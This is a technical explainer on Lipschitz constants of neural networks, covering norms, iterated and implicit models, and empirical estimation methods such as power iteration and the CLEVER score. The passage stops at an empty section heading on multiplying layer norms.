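# Lipschitz constants as a measure of a neural network's sensitivity, and how repeated application changes them

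## What a Lipschitz constant measures, and what it means to apply a network repeatedly

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can magnify a change in its input. If the constant is 3, moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than three times that distance, and 3 is the smallest number for which this is true. For a trained neural network, the constant measures how far a small disturbance of the input, such as noise in an image, can move the output. A large constant means that a tiny change has a big effect for at least some inputs. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) points out that a network with a constant near zero over its whole input space would be essentially useless, since its output would hardly respond to anything.

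Some networks apply one learned step many times, using each output as the next input. In these networks, the Lipschitz constant of a single step can be a poor guide to that of the whole computation.

### The worst-case ratio

Take a function $f$ and two different inputs $x$ and $x'$. Divide the distance between the outputs by the distance between the inputs. The Lipschitz constant is the supremum of that ratio over all pairs, meaning the smallest number that no ratio exceeds:

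$$L = \sup_{x \neq x'} \frac{\|f(x) - f(x')\|}{\|x - x'\|}$$

A linear map with two inputs and two outputs is small enough to work through by hand:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = (2x_1 + 2x_2,\; x_1 - x_2)$$

Because the map is linear, the change in the output depends only on the change in the input, not on where the input starts. The change $(1, 0)$ has length 1 and produces the output change $(2, 1)$, of length $\sqrt{5}$, so the ratio is about 2.24. The change $(1, -1)$ produces $(0, 2)$, for a ratio of about 1.41. The change $(1, 1)$ produces $(4, 0)$, for a ratio of $4/\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.83.

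That last direction gives the largest possible ratio. For a general change $(a, b)$, the squared output length is $4(a+b)^2 + (a-b)^2$, and the squared input length is half of $(a+b)^2 + (a-b)^2$. The squared ratio therefore never exceeds 8, and the constant is $\sqrt{8}$, about 2.83. Testing only the first two changes would have given an estimate of 2.24. The largest ratio found by testing pairs of inputs is never above the constant, but it can be below it if the tests miss the worst pair.

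### Global and local constants

Some ordinary functions have no global Lipschitz constant. One example is $1/x$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, excluding 0. For two inputs $a$ and $b$, the ratio of the change in output to the change in input is $1/(ab)$. This ratio is 2 for 0.5 and 1, 50 for 0.1 and 0.2, and 5,000 for 0.01 and 0.02. It grows without limit as the inputs approach zero, so no finite number bounds it for every pair.

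The function is still locally Lipschitz, meaning that every point of the interval has a neighbourhood with a finite Lipschitz constant. This local Lipschitz constant is the worst-case ratio between inputs in that neighbourhood. Between 0.05 and 0.15, a neighbourhood of 0.1, the ratio never exceeds $1/0.05^2 = 400$, so the local constant is 400.

A local constant depends on the size of the neighbourhood, so it is incomplete unless the neighbourhood is given too. As the interval around 0.1 shrinks, the local constant falls from 400 towards 100, the steepness of the curve at 0.1 itself. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, defines the local constant by letting the neighbourhood shrink to the point, which gives 100 here. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, instead define it over any chosen open set.

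The distinction matters for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Their central operation is self-attention, in which each element of a sequence takes a weighted average over all the elements, with weights that depend on the elements themselves. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that the standard dot-product version has no global constant. The proof uses the case where one element is zero. That element weights all the elements equally, so its output is the plain average of the sequence. Changing it slightly makes the weights unequal, and the average moves further when the other elements are more spread out.

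The effect appears even in the simplest case, with one number per element and an attention weight of 1. For the sequence $(0, c, -c)$, the first output changes with the first input at a rate of $(1 + 2c^2)/3$, which is 1 when $c$ is 1, 67 when $c$ is 10, and 6,667 when $c$ is 100. This growth has to stop if the inputs are bounded, and Kim and colleagues note that self-attention then has a finite Lipschitz constant. Its size depends on the range of inputs allowed. The explicit bounds collected in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) also grow with the length of the sequence.

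### The Jacobian, and why the choice of norm matters

The constant can also be found from derivatives, instead of by comparing pairs of inputs. The Jacobian of a function at a point is the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs, with one row per output and one column per input. Very close to the point, the function behaves like the linear map with that matrix. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector's Euclidean length, and it equals the largest singular value. For the linear map above, the Jacobian is the same everywhere, with rows $(2, 2)$ and $(1, -1)$, and its spectral norm is $\sqrt{8}$. For $1/x$, the Jacobian is the slope, and its norm is $1/x^2$.

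For a differentiable function on a convex domain (one that contains the straight segment between any two of its points), the Lipschitz constant equals the supremum of the Jacobian's spectral norm over the domain:

$$L = \sup_{x} \|J_f(x)\|_2$$

The constant cannot be smaller than the spectral norm of the Jacobian at any point, because a tiny step in the direction that the Jacobian stretches most gives a ratio of output change to input change as close as one likes to that norm. It also cannot be larger than the supremum of these norms over all points. If the norm is at most $M$ everywhere on the straight line from $x$ to $x'$, then as the input moves along that line, the output moves at most $M$ times as fast, so it ends up at most $M\|x - x'\|$ from where it began. *Tight Lower Bounds under Matched High-Order Hölder Smoothness and Uniform Convexity* (2026) gives this argument as a short formal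 proof.

The walk has to stay inside the domain, and convexity guarantees that it does. Suppose a function equals 0 on the interval from 0 to 1, equals 1 on the interval from 1.01 to 2, and is undefined between them. Its slope is zero wherever it is defined, but the points 1 and 1.01 are 0.01 apart and their outputs differ by 1, so the Lipschitz constant is 100. Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues (2025) observe in *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* that Jordan and Dimakis left the convexity condition out of their theorem, although their proof relies on it.

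Many networks are not differentiable everywhere. The common activation function ReLU, $\max(0, x)$, has a kink at zero. Jordan and Dimakis handle kinks with a generalised Jacobian, the set of all limits of Jacobians at nearby differentiable points, together with all weighted averages of those limits. For ReLU at zero, this set contains every slope from 0 to 1. Software that computes derivatives automatically can return wrong values at kinks. For example, $2x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but PyTorch returns 2 at zero because it sets the slope of ReLU there to 0.

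These numbers also depend on how one measures length. Besides Euclidean length, researchers often use the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest absolute value among the coordinates, and the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute values. Nair gives simple formulas for a matrix's stretch factor in these two norms. For $\ell_\infty$ it is the largest sum of absolute values in any row, and for $\ell_1$ it is the largest such sum in any column. The two-input map above has constant 2.83 in Euclidean length, 4 in $\ell_\infty$ and 3 in $\ell_1$.

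The gap becomes large when a function has many inputs. The function that adds up 10,000 numbers, about as many as there are pixels in a small greyscale image, has a constant of 100 in Euclidean length, 10,000 in $\ell_\infty$ and 1 in $\ell_1$. Constants from different papers can therefore be compared only after checking the norms, and some authors use one norm for inputs and another for outputs. Softmax, the function that turns a list of scores into probabilities, is a rare exception to this dependence on the norm. Nair proved that its constant is 1/2 in every $\ell_p$ norm, a family that includes all three norms above. Much earlier work had assumed a constant of 1.

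### Applying an update until it settles

Now let a network feed its result back into itself. Write $y_t$ for the state after $t$ steps, $x$ for the input, and $G$ for the learned update:

$$y_{t+1} = G(y_t, x)$$

A fixed point is a state $y^*$ that the update leaves unchanged, so that $y^* = G(y^*, x)$. For example, the update $G(y, x) = y/2 + x$ has the fixed point 2 when $x = 1$. Repeated updates approach 2 whether the starting state is 10 (10, 6, 4, 3, 2.5, 2.25, ...) or 0 (0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, ...).

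Each step of the toy example halves the distance between any two states, so its contraction factor is 1/2. An update has a contraction factor if, with the input held fixed, it multiplies the distance between any two states by at most some constant below 1. Stefan Banach published a theorem in 1922 which implies that such an update on Euclidean space has exactly one fixed point. Repeated application converges to that point from any start, and each step multiplies the remaining distance by at most the contraction factor. There can't be two fixed points, because the update would have to bring them closer together while moving neither.

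The theorem requires a single factor below 1 that works for every pair of states. The update $y + 1/y$, for $y$ of at least 1, brings any two states closer together but has no fixed point, because it always increases $y$. The shrinking gets weaker as the states grow, so no factor below 1 works for every pair.

A learned update is not guaranteed to be a contraction. El Ghaoui, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Deep Learning*, point out that the fixed-point equation may have no solution or several. For example, $y = \max(0, 2y + b)$ has two solutions, 0 and 1, when $b = -1$, and none when $b = 1$. For updates of the form $\mathrm{ReLU}(Ay + Bx)$, they give a sufficient condition: if the absolute values in each row of the matrix $A$ sum to less than 1, there is exactly one fixed point and iteration converges to it.

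That test checks for contraction in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, and here too the result depends on the norm. Let $A$ have rows $(0.5, 0.6)$ and $(0, 0.5)$. Its largest row sum is 1.1, so it fails the test. But its spectral norm is 0.88, so the update is a contraction in the Euclidean norm. Rescaling the state can also make the update pass the row-sum test. If we record the second coordinate at twice its value, the 0.6 becomes 0.3 and the largest row sum falls to 0.8.

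Implicit models are one of two families of network that work by repetition. The output of an implicit model is the fixed point of its update. *Deep Equilibrium Models* (Bai, Kolter and Koltun, 2019) introduced the best-known version, and "deep equilibrium model" is now another name for the family. These networks need not apply the update repeatedly, because any root-finding method that locates the fixed point will work. Training differentiates through the fixed point directly, without storing the intermediate states, which cut memory use by up to 88% in the paper's language-modelling experiments.

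A looped transformer applies the same block of transformer layers a chosen number of times, whether or not the state has settled by then. The design is appealing because the model might solve harder problems than those it was trained on by looping more times, as *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) describes. Looping adds depth without adding parameters. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) counts twenty applications of a four-layer block as one pass through an 80-layer network with shared weights.

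### Sensitivity to the start and sensitivity to the input

An iterated network has two quantities that someone might disturb, and it responds to them very differently. One is the starting state $y_0$. The other is the input $x$, which enters the update at every step. In the toy update $y/2 + x$, both responses are easy to compute:

| Updates applied | Change in state per unit change in $y_0$ | Change in state per unit change in $x$ |
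|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 1.998 |

The influence of the starting state shrinks towards zero, while the influence of the input grows towards 2. A contraction factor describes only the middle column, because it compares two states under the same input. On its own, it doesn't limit how much the state can change when the input changes. The Lipschitz constant that matters to a user is in the right-hand column. It is the constant of the $t$-step map, the function from $x$ to the state after $t$ updates.

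Sensitivity to the input differs from sensitivity to the starting state only because the network receives $x$ again at every step. Engineers call this input injection, and some papers call it recall. Without it, the input serves only as the starting state, so its influence disappears whenever the starting state's does. Labovich proves that in a network without input injection, the sensitivity to the input vanishes exponentially as the state approaches an attracting fixed point. If the update in such a network is a contraction, every input converges to the same output.

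An update without injection can have several fixed points, in which case the input can still determine which one the iteration reaches. This dependence on the input is weak, and Labovich's experiments suggest that it is of limited use. Small looped transformers without injection had some success on chess and sudoku. On prefix sums, a running tally along a string of bits, they were trained on 32-bit strings and tested on 512-bit strings, and they scored 0% in every configuration.

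The usual remedy, as in the toy update, is to scale down the old state, add the input, and pass the result on. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) describes this additive form of injection as a common way to keep the fixed points dependent on the input. Injection also helps the iteration settle. In tests of randomly initialised 12-layer looped models, *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports stable fixed points with injection under most arrangements of the normalisation layers, and none without it. The arrangement used in the Ouro models stayed unstable even with injection.

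Injection lets the input keep its influence, and that influence can become surprisingly large. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Expressive Power of Implicit Models*, give an update that computes $1/x$ without ever dividing. With a step size of 0.5 it reads

$$G(y, x) = y - 0.5\,(xy - 1)$$

For every $x$ above 0 and up to 1, this update is a contraction in $y$ with fixed point $1/x$. At $x = 0.1$, each update multiplies the distance between two states by 0.95, and a state starting from $y_0 = 0$ climbs toward 10. With the incoming state held fixed, a small change in $x$ shifts the result of any single update on this path by at most 5 times its size. After the first update, the state is 0.5 for every $x$, so its sensitivity to $x$ is zero. At the fixed point, that sensitivity is 100, and it grows without bound as $x$ approaches 0. Repeating the update therefore makes the output more sensitive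 to $x$, even though each update brings states closer together.

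## Estimating the constant from perturbed inputs

A trained network has too many pairs of inputs to test them all, so people estimate its Lipschitz constant from a sample. They change an input slightly, measure how far the output moves, and divide that distance by the size of the input change. Choosing which changes to try is hard because the ones that move the output most can be extremely rare.

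### The procedure

1. Choose the inputs. Examples from a test set show how the network behaves on realistic data, while random points cover more of the domain.
2. Choose a norm for the inputs and a norm for the outputs.
3. Choose the kind of perturbation and its size. It can be random noise, a structured change such as brightening a whole image, or a change that an optimiser has tuned to move the output as far as possible.
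4. Run the network on the original input and on the perturbed one, keeping everything else the same.
5. Divide the length of the output change by the length of the input change.
6. Repeat for many inputs and perturbations. Report the maximum ratio, a quantile or the mean, and state which one it is, along with the norms, the perturbation size and the number of pairs.

Randomness inside the network can distort the ratio. One source is dropout, a training technique that switches off random units. If dropout changes the output by 0.01 between two runs and the perturbation has length 0.001, it can add up to 10 to the ratio. Dropout therefore has to be off, or both runs have to switch off the same units.

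The denominator should be the change that reached the network. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.95, the perturbation adds 0.1, and the software clips the result to the maximum of 1. The pixel changed by only 0.05, so dividing by 0.1 would give half the correct ratio.

### Maximum, quantile or mean

The largest ratio in the sample is the empirical Lipschitz constant. It is a lower bound on the true constant, which also covers the untested pairs. Adding pairs can only raise the estimate or leave it unchanged.

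The maximum ratio estimates the Lipschitz constant, while the mean and the quantiles describe how the ratios are distributed. For example, a function of one variable whose slope is 1 on 99% of its domain and 50 on the remaining 1% has a Lipschitz constant of 50. With very small perturbations at random inputs, the mean ratio is about 1.49 and the 95th percentile is 1, and more samples only make these two estimates more precise. The maximum approaches 50 because larger samples are more likely to include an input from the steep region. A sample of 100 random inputs has a 63% chance of including one, and a sample of 1,000 is almost certain to.

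The mean is more useful for some purposes, such as estimating how much ordinary sensor noise will typically move the output. Ashlagi, Gottlieb and Kontorovich (2020), in *Functions with average smoothness*, point out that a single pair of points can make the Lipschitz constant arbitrarily large even if the function is nearly constant everywhere else. They base a theory of learning on the average of the local slopes instead, which can be far smaller. But people usually want a Lipschitz constant so they can rule out bad cases, and an average can't do that.

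The maximum tends to rise with the number of pairs tested, so two networks' estimates are comparable only if both come from the same number of pairs and the same kind of search.

### Random directions miss the steepest one

Random noise is a poor way to look for the worst case in a network with many inputs. For example, a linear map with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs might have one singular value of 10 and 999 of 1. It would stretch one direction by a factor of 10 and every perpendicular direction by a factor of 1, so its Lipschitz constant would be 10.

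Take a perturbation of length 1, and let $u$ be its component along the steep direction. The squared length of the output change is

$$100u^2 + (1 - u^2) = 1 + 99u^2$$

A random direction has, on average, 1/1,000 of its squared length in each of its 1,000 components. The map therefore stretches a typical random perturbation by a factor of about $\sqrt{1.099}$, or 1.05. Someone who tested a handful of random directions would conclude that the map hardly magnifies perturbations.

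Sampling more random directions raises the estimate very slowly. Among 1,000 directions, the largest $u^2$ is typically about 0.0115, which gives a ratio of about 1.5. Among a million, the largest ratio is typically about 1.85. An even chance of finding a ratio of 5, half the true constant, would require more than $10^{60}$ directions.

Structured perturbations do better than noise if their structure happens to match the steep direction. Suppose the 1,000 inputs are pixels and the steep direction brightens them all equally. Then a uniform change in brightness gives the full ratio of 10 on the first try, while changing one pixel gives 1.05, no better than noise. If the steep direction is instead a single pixel, changing each pixel in turn finds it within 1,000 tests, while the uniform brightness change gives 1.05. Structured perturbations also suit questions about a particular kind of change.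 Liu and colleagues, for example, used sets of perturbed inputs to measure trained implicit models.

The remaining option is to use gradient ascent to search for the direction that changes the output most. The search starts from a random perturbation $\delta$ of fixed length. Each step computes the gradient of $\tfrac12\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|^2$ with respect to $\delta$, moves $\delta$ in that direction, and rescales it to the fixed length. Starting from $\delta = 0$ would fail because the output change there is zero, and so is the gradient.

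This procedure is close to projected gradient descent, the standard way to construct adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier go wrong. Projected gradient descent maximises the classifier's loss instead of the output change. Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024) warn in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* that such searches can fail, for example because the step size is badly chosen or the surface being searched is not smooth enough, making the network look more robust than it is. They suspect that undetected failures of this kind explain some of the contradictory claims about whether larger networks are more robust. They therefore test for known failures and add an ensemble of four attacks, one of which uses random search and needs no gradients. An optimised perturbation usually gives a much better estimate than a random one,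 but the estimate is still a lower bound.

### Power iteration on the Jacobian

For very short perturbations, the search for the worst direction has an efficient solution. Close to an input $x$, the output change is $J\delta$, where $J$ is the Jacobian at $x$, and the gradient in the optimisation above becomes $J^\top J\delta$. Replacing $\delta$ with that gradient and rescaling, over and over, is an old algorithm called power iteration. It finds the spectral norm of $J$:

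1. Pick a random direction $v$ of length 1.
2. Compute $w = Jv$.
3. Compute $z = J^\top w$.
4. Replace $v$ with $z/\|z\|$, and return to step 2 for as many rounds as desired.
5. Return $\|Jv\|$ as the estimate.

Automatic differentiation, the technique that deep learning software uses to compute gradients, gives the two products without constructing $J$. For an image classifier with 150,528 inputs and 1,000 outputs, $J$ would have about 150 million entries. Forward mode computes $Jv$, and reverse mode, better known as backpropagation, computes $J^\top w$. Each product takes about as much computation as a few runs of the network.

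The method works because $J^\top J$ multiplies each component of $v$ by the square of the corresponding singular value. In the 1,000-dimensional example, one round multiplies the steep component by 100 and the others by 1. A typical random direction has a ratio of 1.05. One round raises it to about 9.5, and a second raises it to 9.99995, which no feasible number of random directions could reach.

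For the earlier two-input map, with output $(2x_1 + 2x_2,\; x_1 - x_2)$, the matrix $J^\top J$ has rows $(5, 3)$ and $(3, 5)$. Without the rescaling, which doesn't affect the direction, the iteration runs as follows:

| Rounds | Direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 2.236 |
| 1 | (5, 3) | 2.765 |
| 2 | (34, 30) | 2.824 |
| 3 | (260, 252) | 2.828 |

The directions approach $(1, 1)$, and the ratios approach the true constant, $\sqrt{8}$.

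Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, showed that backpropagation alone is enough when the function is a linear map plus a constant, $f(v) = Mv + b$. The gradient of $\tfrac12\|f(v) - f(0)\|^2$ is then $M^\top M v$, so one gradient calculation replaces the separate multiplications by $M$ and $M^\top$. They used this for single layers, including convolutions, whose matrices are awkward to write out. Applying it to a whole network requires first replacing the network with its linear approximation at the chosen input.

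Stopping power iteration early can only underestimate the spectral norm, because no direction of length 1 gives a ratio above it. Luo and colleagues say the error after $T$ rounds shrinks as $(\sigma_2/\sigma_1)^T$, where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the largest and second-largest singular values. In the two-input example it shrinks faster, by a factor of up to about 16 per round. Nearly equal singular values slow the search for the exact direction but barely affect the estimate. If the top two are 10 and 9.9, any mixture of their directions gives a ratio between 9.9 and 10.

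Power iteration finds the direction in which the network is most sensitive at one input, and so gives the norm of the Jacobian there. The Lipschitz constant is the largest such norm over all inputs, so estimating it also requires a search over inputs. The simplest way is to repeat the calculation at many data points and keep the largest result, as Khromov and Singh do for the training inputs.

Another method is to maximise the norm by gradient ascent on the input. Luo and colleagues used this to check the constants of common activation functions. The sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, has its steepest slope, 1/4, at $x = 0$. Earlier work, including Scaman and Virmaux's paper, had given the sigmoid's constant as 1.

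Gradient ascent on the Jacobian norm needs second derivatives, so it does not work for ReLU networks. A ReLU network is linear on each of many small regions, so its Jacobian is constant within a region and the gradient of the norm is zero. It is better to optimise a perturbation long enough to cross between regions, or to sample many points.

### Choosing the step size

A perturbation that is too large averages steep parts of the function with flatter ones. Suppose a function of one variable is 0 up to $x = 0$, rises linearly to 1 over the next 0.01, and then stays at 1. Its Lipschitz constant is 100. Inputs at the two ends of the ramp give a ratio of output change to input change of 100. If the inputs are 1 apart, with the ramp between them, the ratio is 1.

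If the perturbation is too small, the ratio reflects rounding error. Single-precision arithmetic, which many networks use, keeps about seven significant digits, so an output near 1 can be wrong by $10^{-7}$. Dividing that error by a step of $10^{-6}$ adds 0.1 to the ratio. Rounding also affects the input. In single precision, adding $10^{-8}$ to 0.5 gives exactly 0.5, so the network never receives the perturbation.

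Suppose the aim is to measure the slope at one point, the output error is $10^{-7}$, and the slope changes by 1 for each unit of distance. A step of length $h$ then adds a rounding error of up to $10^{-7}/h$ and an averaging error of $h/2$:

| Step | Rounding error | Averaging error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.1 | 0.0000005 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.00005 |
| 0.00045 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.005 |
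| 0.1 | 0.000001 | 0.05 |

The best step here is about 0.00045, where the two errors are equal. Nobody knows a real network's curvature in advance, so it makes sense to try several step sizes, each ten times the last. The ratio should be roughly constant over a middle range. If it grows about tenfold each time the step shrinks tenfold, the measurement is mostly rounding error.

A long step still gives a valid lower bound because it compares two real inputs, so its ratio can't exceed the true constant. Rounding error can push the ratio above the true constant. Taking the maximum makes this worse because it picks out the pairs whose ratios rounding error increased.

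Automatic differentiation avoids the division by a small number, so it is usually the safer way to measure the slope at a point, but it gives no information about the function away from that point. If a function changes in jumps and is flat between them, its derivative is zero at almost every input, but comparing the outputs for two inputs on either side of a jump reveals the change.

### What a finite sample can establish

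Suppose someone samples 1,000 random points between 0 and 1 and finds no ratio above 2. The constant could still be 1,000, because the function could have a triangular spike 0.01 high and 0.00002 wide, whose sides have a slope of 1,000. There is a 98% chance that all 1,000 points would miss the spike, leaving every measurement the same as without it. A narrower spike could be steeper still. Without further assumptions, no finite set of measurements puts an upper limit on the constant.

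A lower bound on the constant can be estimated even from noisy measurements. Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, considers a simulation whose outputs have random, normally distributed errors. For each candidate constant, the method checks whether any function with at most that constant fits the data about as well as the noise would allow. The smallest candidate that passes is a lower confidence bound, which the true constant exceeds with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Keslin proves that the bound approaches the true constant as the number of sampled points grows. For a network with no randomness, the smallest constant that fits the data is the largest ratio in the sample.

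Getting an upper bound from samples requires an assumption about how the network behaves between them. Suppose the norm of the Jacobian changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance, and every point of the domain lies within a distance $r$ of a tested point. Then the constant is at most the largest norm found plus $Mr$. However, the number of points in a grid grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With ten values for each input, a grid needs 100 points for two inputs, 100,000 for five, and $10^{784}$ for the 784 pixels of a small image of a handwritten digit. Scaman and Virmaux use a grid search as a reference for other methods but recommend it only for about five inputs or fewer.

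Random sampling has the same problem. If the steep region fills a small fraction $p$ of the domain, it takes about $3/p$ random points to have a 95% chance of hitting it. A region that spans half the range of every input fills about one millionth of the domain with 20 inputs, and about $10^{-236}$ of it with 784 inputs. Ashlagi and colleagues cite a related result, that learning a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ on $d$ inputs takes on the order of $L^d$ examples. This rate applies to learning the function rather than estimating its constant, but it grows with dimension in the same way.

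Some methods try to extrapolate from the sample instead. In *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation*, Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues (2019) wanted to control machines whose behaviour is partly unknown, using only past data. They treat the ratios computed from pairs of data points as draws from a distribution whose maximum is the Lipschitz constant. They fit a smooth curve to the distribution of these ratios and estimate the constant as the point where the curve falls nearly to zero at its upper end.

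The method assumes that the data surround the point where the function is steepest. For $1.5\sin q$, whose slope is greatest at zero, data on both sides of zero are enough. If all the data lie between 0.5 and 2.5, the steepest slope in that range is about 1.32, and more data from that range cannot show that the constant is 1.5.

### The CLEVER score

The best-known extrapolation method for neural networks is the CLEVER score (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), which Weng, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018). It estimates how far an input has to move before a classifier's predicted class changes.

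Suppose the classifier assigns an input $x_0$ to class $c$, and let $j be another class. Let $g(x)$ be the score of class $c$ minus the score of class $j$, so $g$ is positive at $x_0$ and negative wherever $j$ scores higher than $c$. If $g(x_0)$ is 2 and the local Lipschitz constant of $g$ is 4, $j$ can't score higher than $c$ within a distance of 0.5 from $x_0$. The CLEVER score is this distance, calculated as $g(x_0)$ divided by the estimated constant and capped at the radius of the neighbourhood.

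Since $g$ has only one output, its Jacobian is a single row, the gradient. The norm of the gradient at a point is the steepest slope there, and backpropagation computes it exactly. (When input changes are measured in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the gradient's norm is the sum of the absolute values of its entries.) CLEVER therefore only has to search for the steepest point in the neighbourhood, not for the steepest direction at each point.

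In the main experiments, Weng and colleagues drew 500 batches of 1,024 random points from a ball of radius 5 around the input, and kept the largest gradient norm from each batch. The 500 maxima all lie below the true maximum. To estimate how far below, the authors turned to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in samples. One of its central theorems concerns the maximum of a large number of independent draws. If its distribution settles into a stable shape after suitable rescaling, that shape belongs to one of three families. The authors use the reverse Weibull family, which has a finite upper end $a$:

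$$P(\text{maximum} \le y) = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{a-y}{b}\right)^{c}\right) \quad \text{for } y < a$$

$b$ sets the width of the distribution and $c$ sets its shape (this $c$ is not the class). Fitting $a$, $b$ and $c$ to the batch maxima gives an estimate of $a$, which serves as the Lipschitz constant.

The spread of the batch maxima can indicate how far they fall below the true maximum. Suppose gradient norms are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, and each batch has 99 points. The batch maxima then average 9.9, which is 0.1 below the true maximum, and their standard deviation is also about 0.1. The fit uses that spread to raise the estimate from 9.9 to 10.

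Weng and colleagues also tried an older method that uses slopes between random pairs of points. On a small convolutional network for the CIFAR image set, with randomly chosen rival classes, this method implied that inputs could move by 2.50 on average before the answer changed, but a standard attack changed the answer with an average movement of 0.37. The random pairs had missed the steep directions, as they do in the 1,000-dimensional example. The average CLEVER score was 0.15, below the distance the attack needed.

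CLEVER was practical for large networks of its time. A batch of 1,024 points took 8.9 seconds for the image classifier Inception-v3 on a single graphics card, and 50 or 100 batches were usually enough in the paper's experiments. Fifty batches take about seven and a half minutes for each pair of image and rival class.

The score is not a guaranteed lower bound on the distance to an adversarial example, however. For Inception-v3, the same attack succeeded at a shorter Euclidean distance than the score for 15% to 25% of images, depending on how the rival class was chosen. For two other large networks, the figure was at most 4%. The paper describes the differences for Inception-v3 as fairly small. It also reports that the reverse Weibull distribution fitted the maxima well for nearly all images, but a good fit only describes the regions sampled.

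CLEVER can underestimate or overestimate the local constant. Jordan and Dimakis computed the exact constant for some small networks. CLEVER's estimate was 37% too low for networks that tell handwritten 1s from 7s and 28% too high for networks trained on synthetic data. The largest gradient norm among random points was 42% too low for the first group and 33% too low for the second. CLEVER's extrapolation therefore improved the estimate only slightly for the first group, and it overshot for the second, so the result was no longer a lower bound.

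*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) reports better agreement overall. It compared CLEVER with a method that gives validated results and found that CLEVER's estimates were about 1% too low on average. At one point in the training of a 3,000-neuron network, however, CLEVER estimated the constant at around 127, which the validated method showed was wrong. CLEVER's estimates at all other points were below 4.

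### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

Three months after CLEVER appeared, Goodfellow (2018) argued in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that CLEVER does not solve its intended problem. An attack gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest harmful perturbation, but security requires a lower bound. CLEVER only estimates the lower bound, and its estimate is not guaranteed to be below the size of the smallest harmful perturbation.

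The counterexample places a staircase function, $h(x) = \lceil 255x \rceil / 255$, in front of the network to round each input up to one of 255 levels. The rounding is so fine that the network works almost as before. But the staircase is flat between its jumps, so the gradient is zero at almost every point, and CLEVER treats the network as if its output never changed. For example, if the original network multiplies its input by 10, every sampled gradient is zero once the rounding is added, yet the inputs 0.3 and 0.5 give outputs exactly 2 apart, a ratio of 10.

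A staircase has no finite Lipschitz constant, and CLEVER is only meant for functions that have one, so Goodfellow replaces the jumps with very steep ramps. If the ramps take up one billionth of the interval, there is only about a 1 in 2,000 chance that any of CLEVER's 512,000 samples lands on one. Rounding can cause similar trouble, such as when a sigmoid is so close to its limit that the computer stores its gradient as zero. CLEVER gives no warning in either case, so a user who gets a good score can't tell whether the network is robust or the method has failed.

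In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied that the tool is for designers who know what is inside their own network. A designer who knows about the staircase can have the gradient calculation treat it as if it passed its input through unchanged, since $h(x)$ is close to $x$. They also noted that CLEVER uses automatic differentiation, which avoids the errors that come from dividing by tiny steps, and that it works with the raw class scores, before the final softmax can flatten them.

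They tested the workaround on a 121-layer image classifier, using two kinds of preprocessing that hide gradients: cutting the colour depth from 8 bits to 3, and JPEG compression. The CLEVER scores fell somewhat, whereas they would have risen sharply if the preprocessing had distorted them. With the runner-up class as the rival, the average fell from 0.142 to 0.102 with reduced colour depth and to 0.115 with JPEG compression.

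The reply deals only with gradient masking that the user knows about, and Goodfellow had already acknowledged that removing the staircase might give reasonable estimates. It also doesn't turn the estimate into a bound. A partial safeguard against unnoticed masking is to compute gradients and also compare pairs of inputs a moderate distance apart. If the ratios of output change to input change for these pairs are much larger than the gradients, the network is steeper somewhere between the sampled points than the gradients suggest.

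## Checking the estimate against guaranteed upper bounds

An empirical Lipschitz constant of 8 shows that the true constant is at least 8, but it could be 8.1 or 8 million. A guaranteed upper bound limits it from the other side. If the bound is 9, the estimate is at most 11% too low, and more searching is hardly worthwhile. If the bound is a billion, either the search missed the steepest region or the bound is loose, and you can't tell which from the two numbers alone.

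### Why the exact constant is out of reach

Take a network that adds up the outputs of several ReLU units:

$$f(x) = \sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}(m_k \cdot x)$$

At any given input, the gradient is the sum of the weight vectors $m_k$ of the units that are on. If the weight vectors are linearly independent, every combination of on and off units occurs for some input, so the Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest vector formed by adding up some of the $m_k$.

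With two units and the weight vectors $(2, 1)$ and $(-2, 1)$, the possible sums are zero, either vector alone, and $(0, 2)$. The longest have length $\sqrt5$, so the constant is about 2.24. With 100 units there are about $10^{30}$ sums, and nobody knows a shortcut that works for every set of weights.

Scaman and Virmaux proved that finding the exact constant is NP-hard, even for networks with only two layers of weights. They rewrote a known NP-hard problem, maximising a convex quadratic function over a cube, as the problem of finding the constant of a network like the one above. A method that always found the exact constant in polynomial time would therefore prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out exact answers for small networks such as those that Jordan and Dimakis studied, but people settle for bounds on large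 ones.

### Multiplying the norms of the layers

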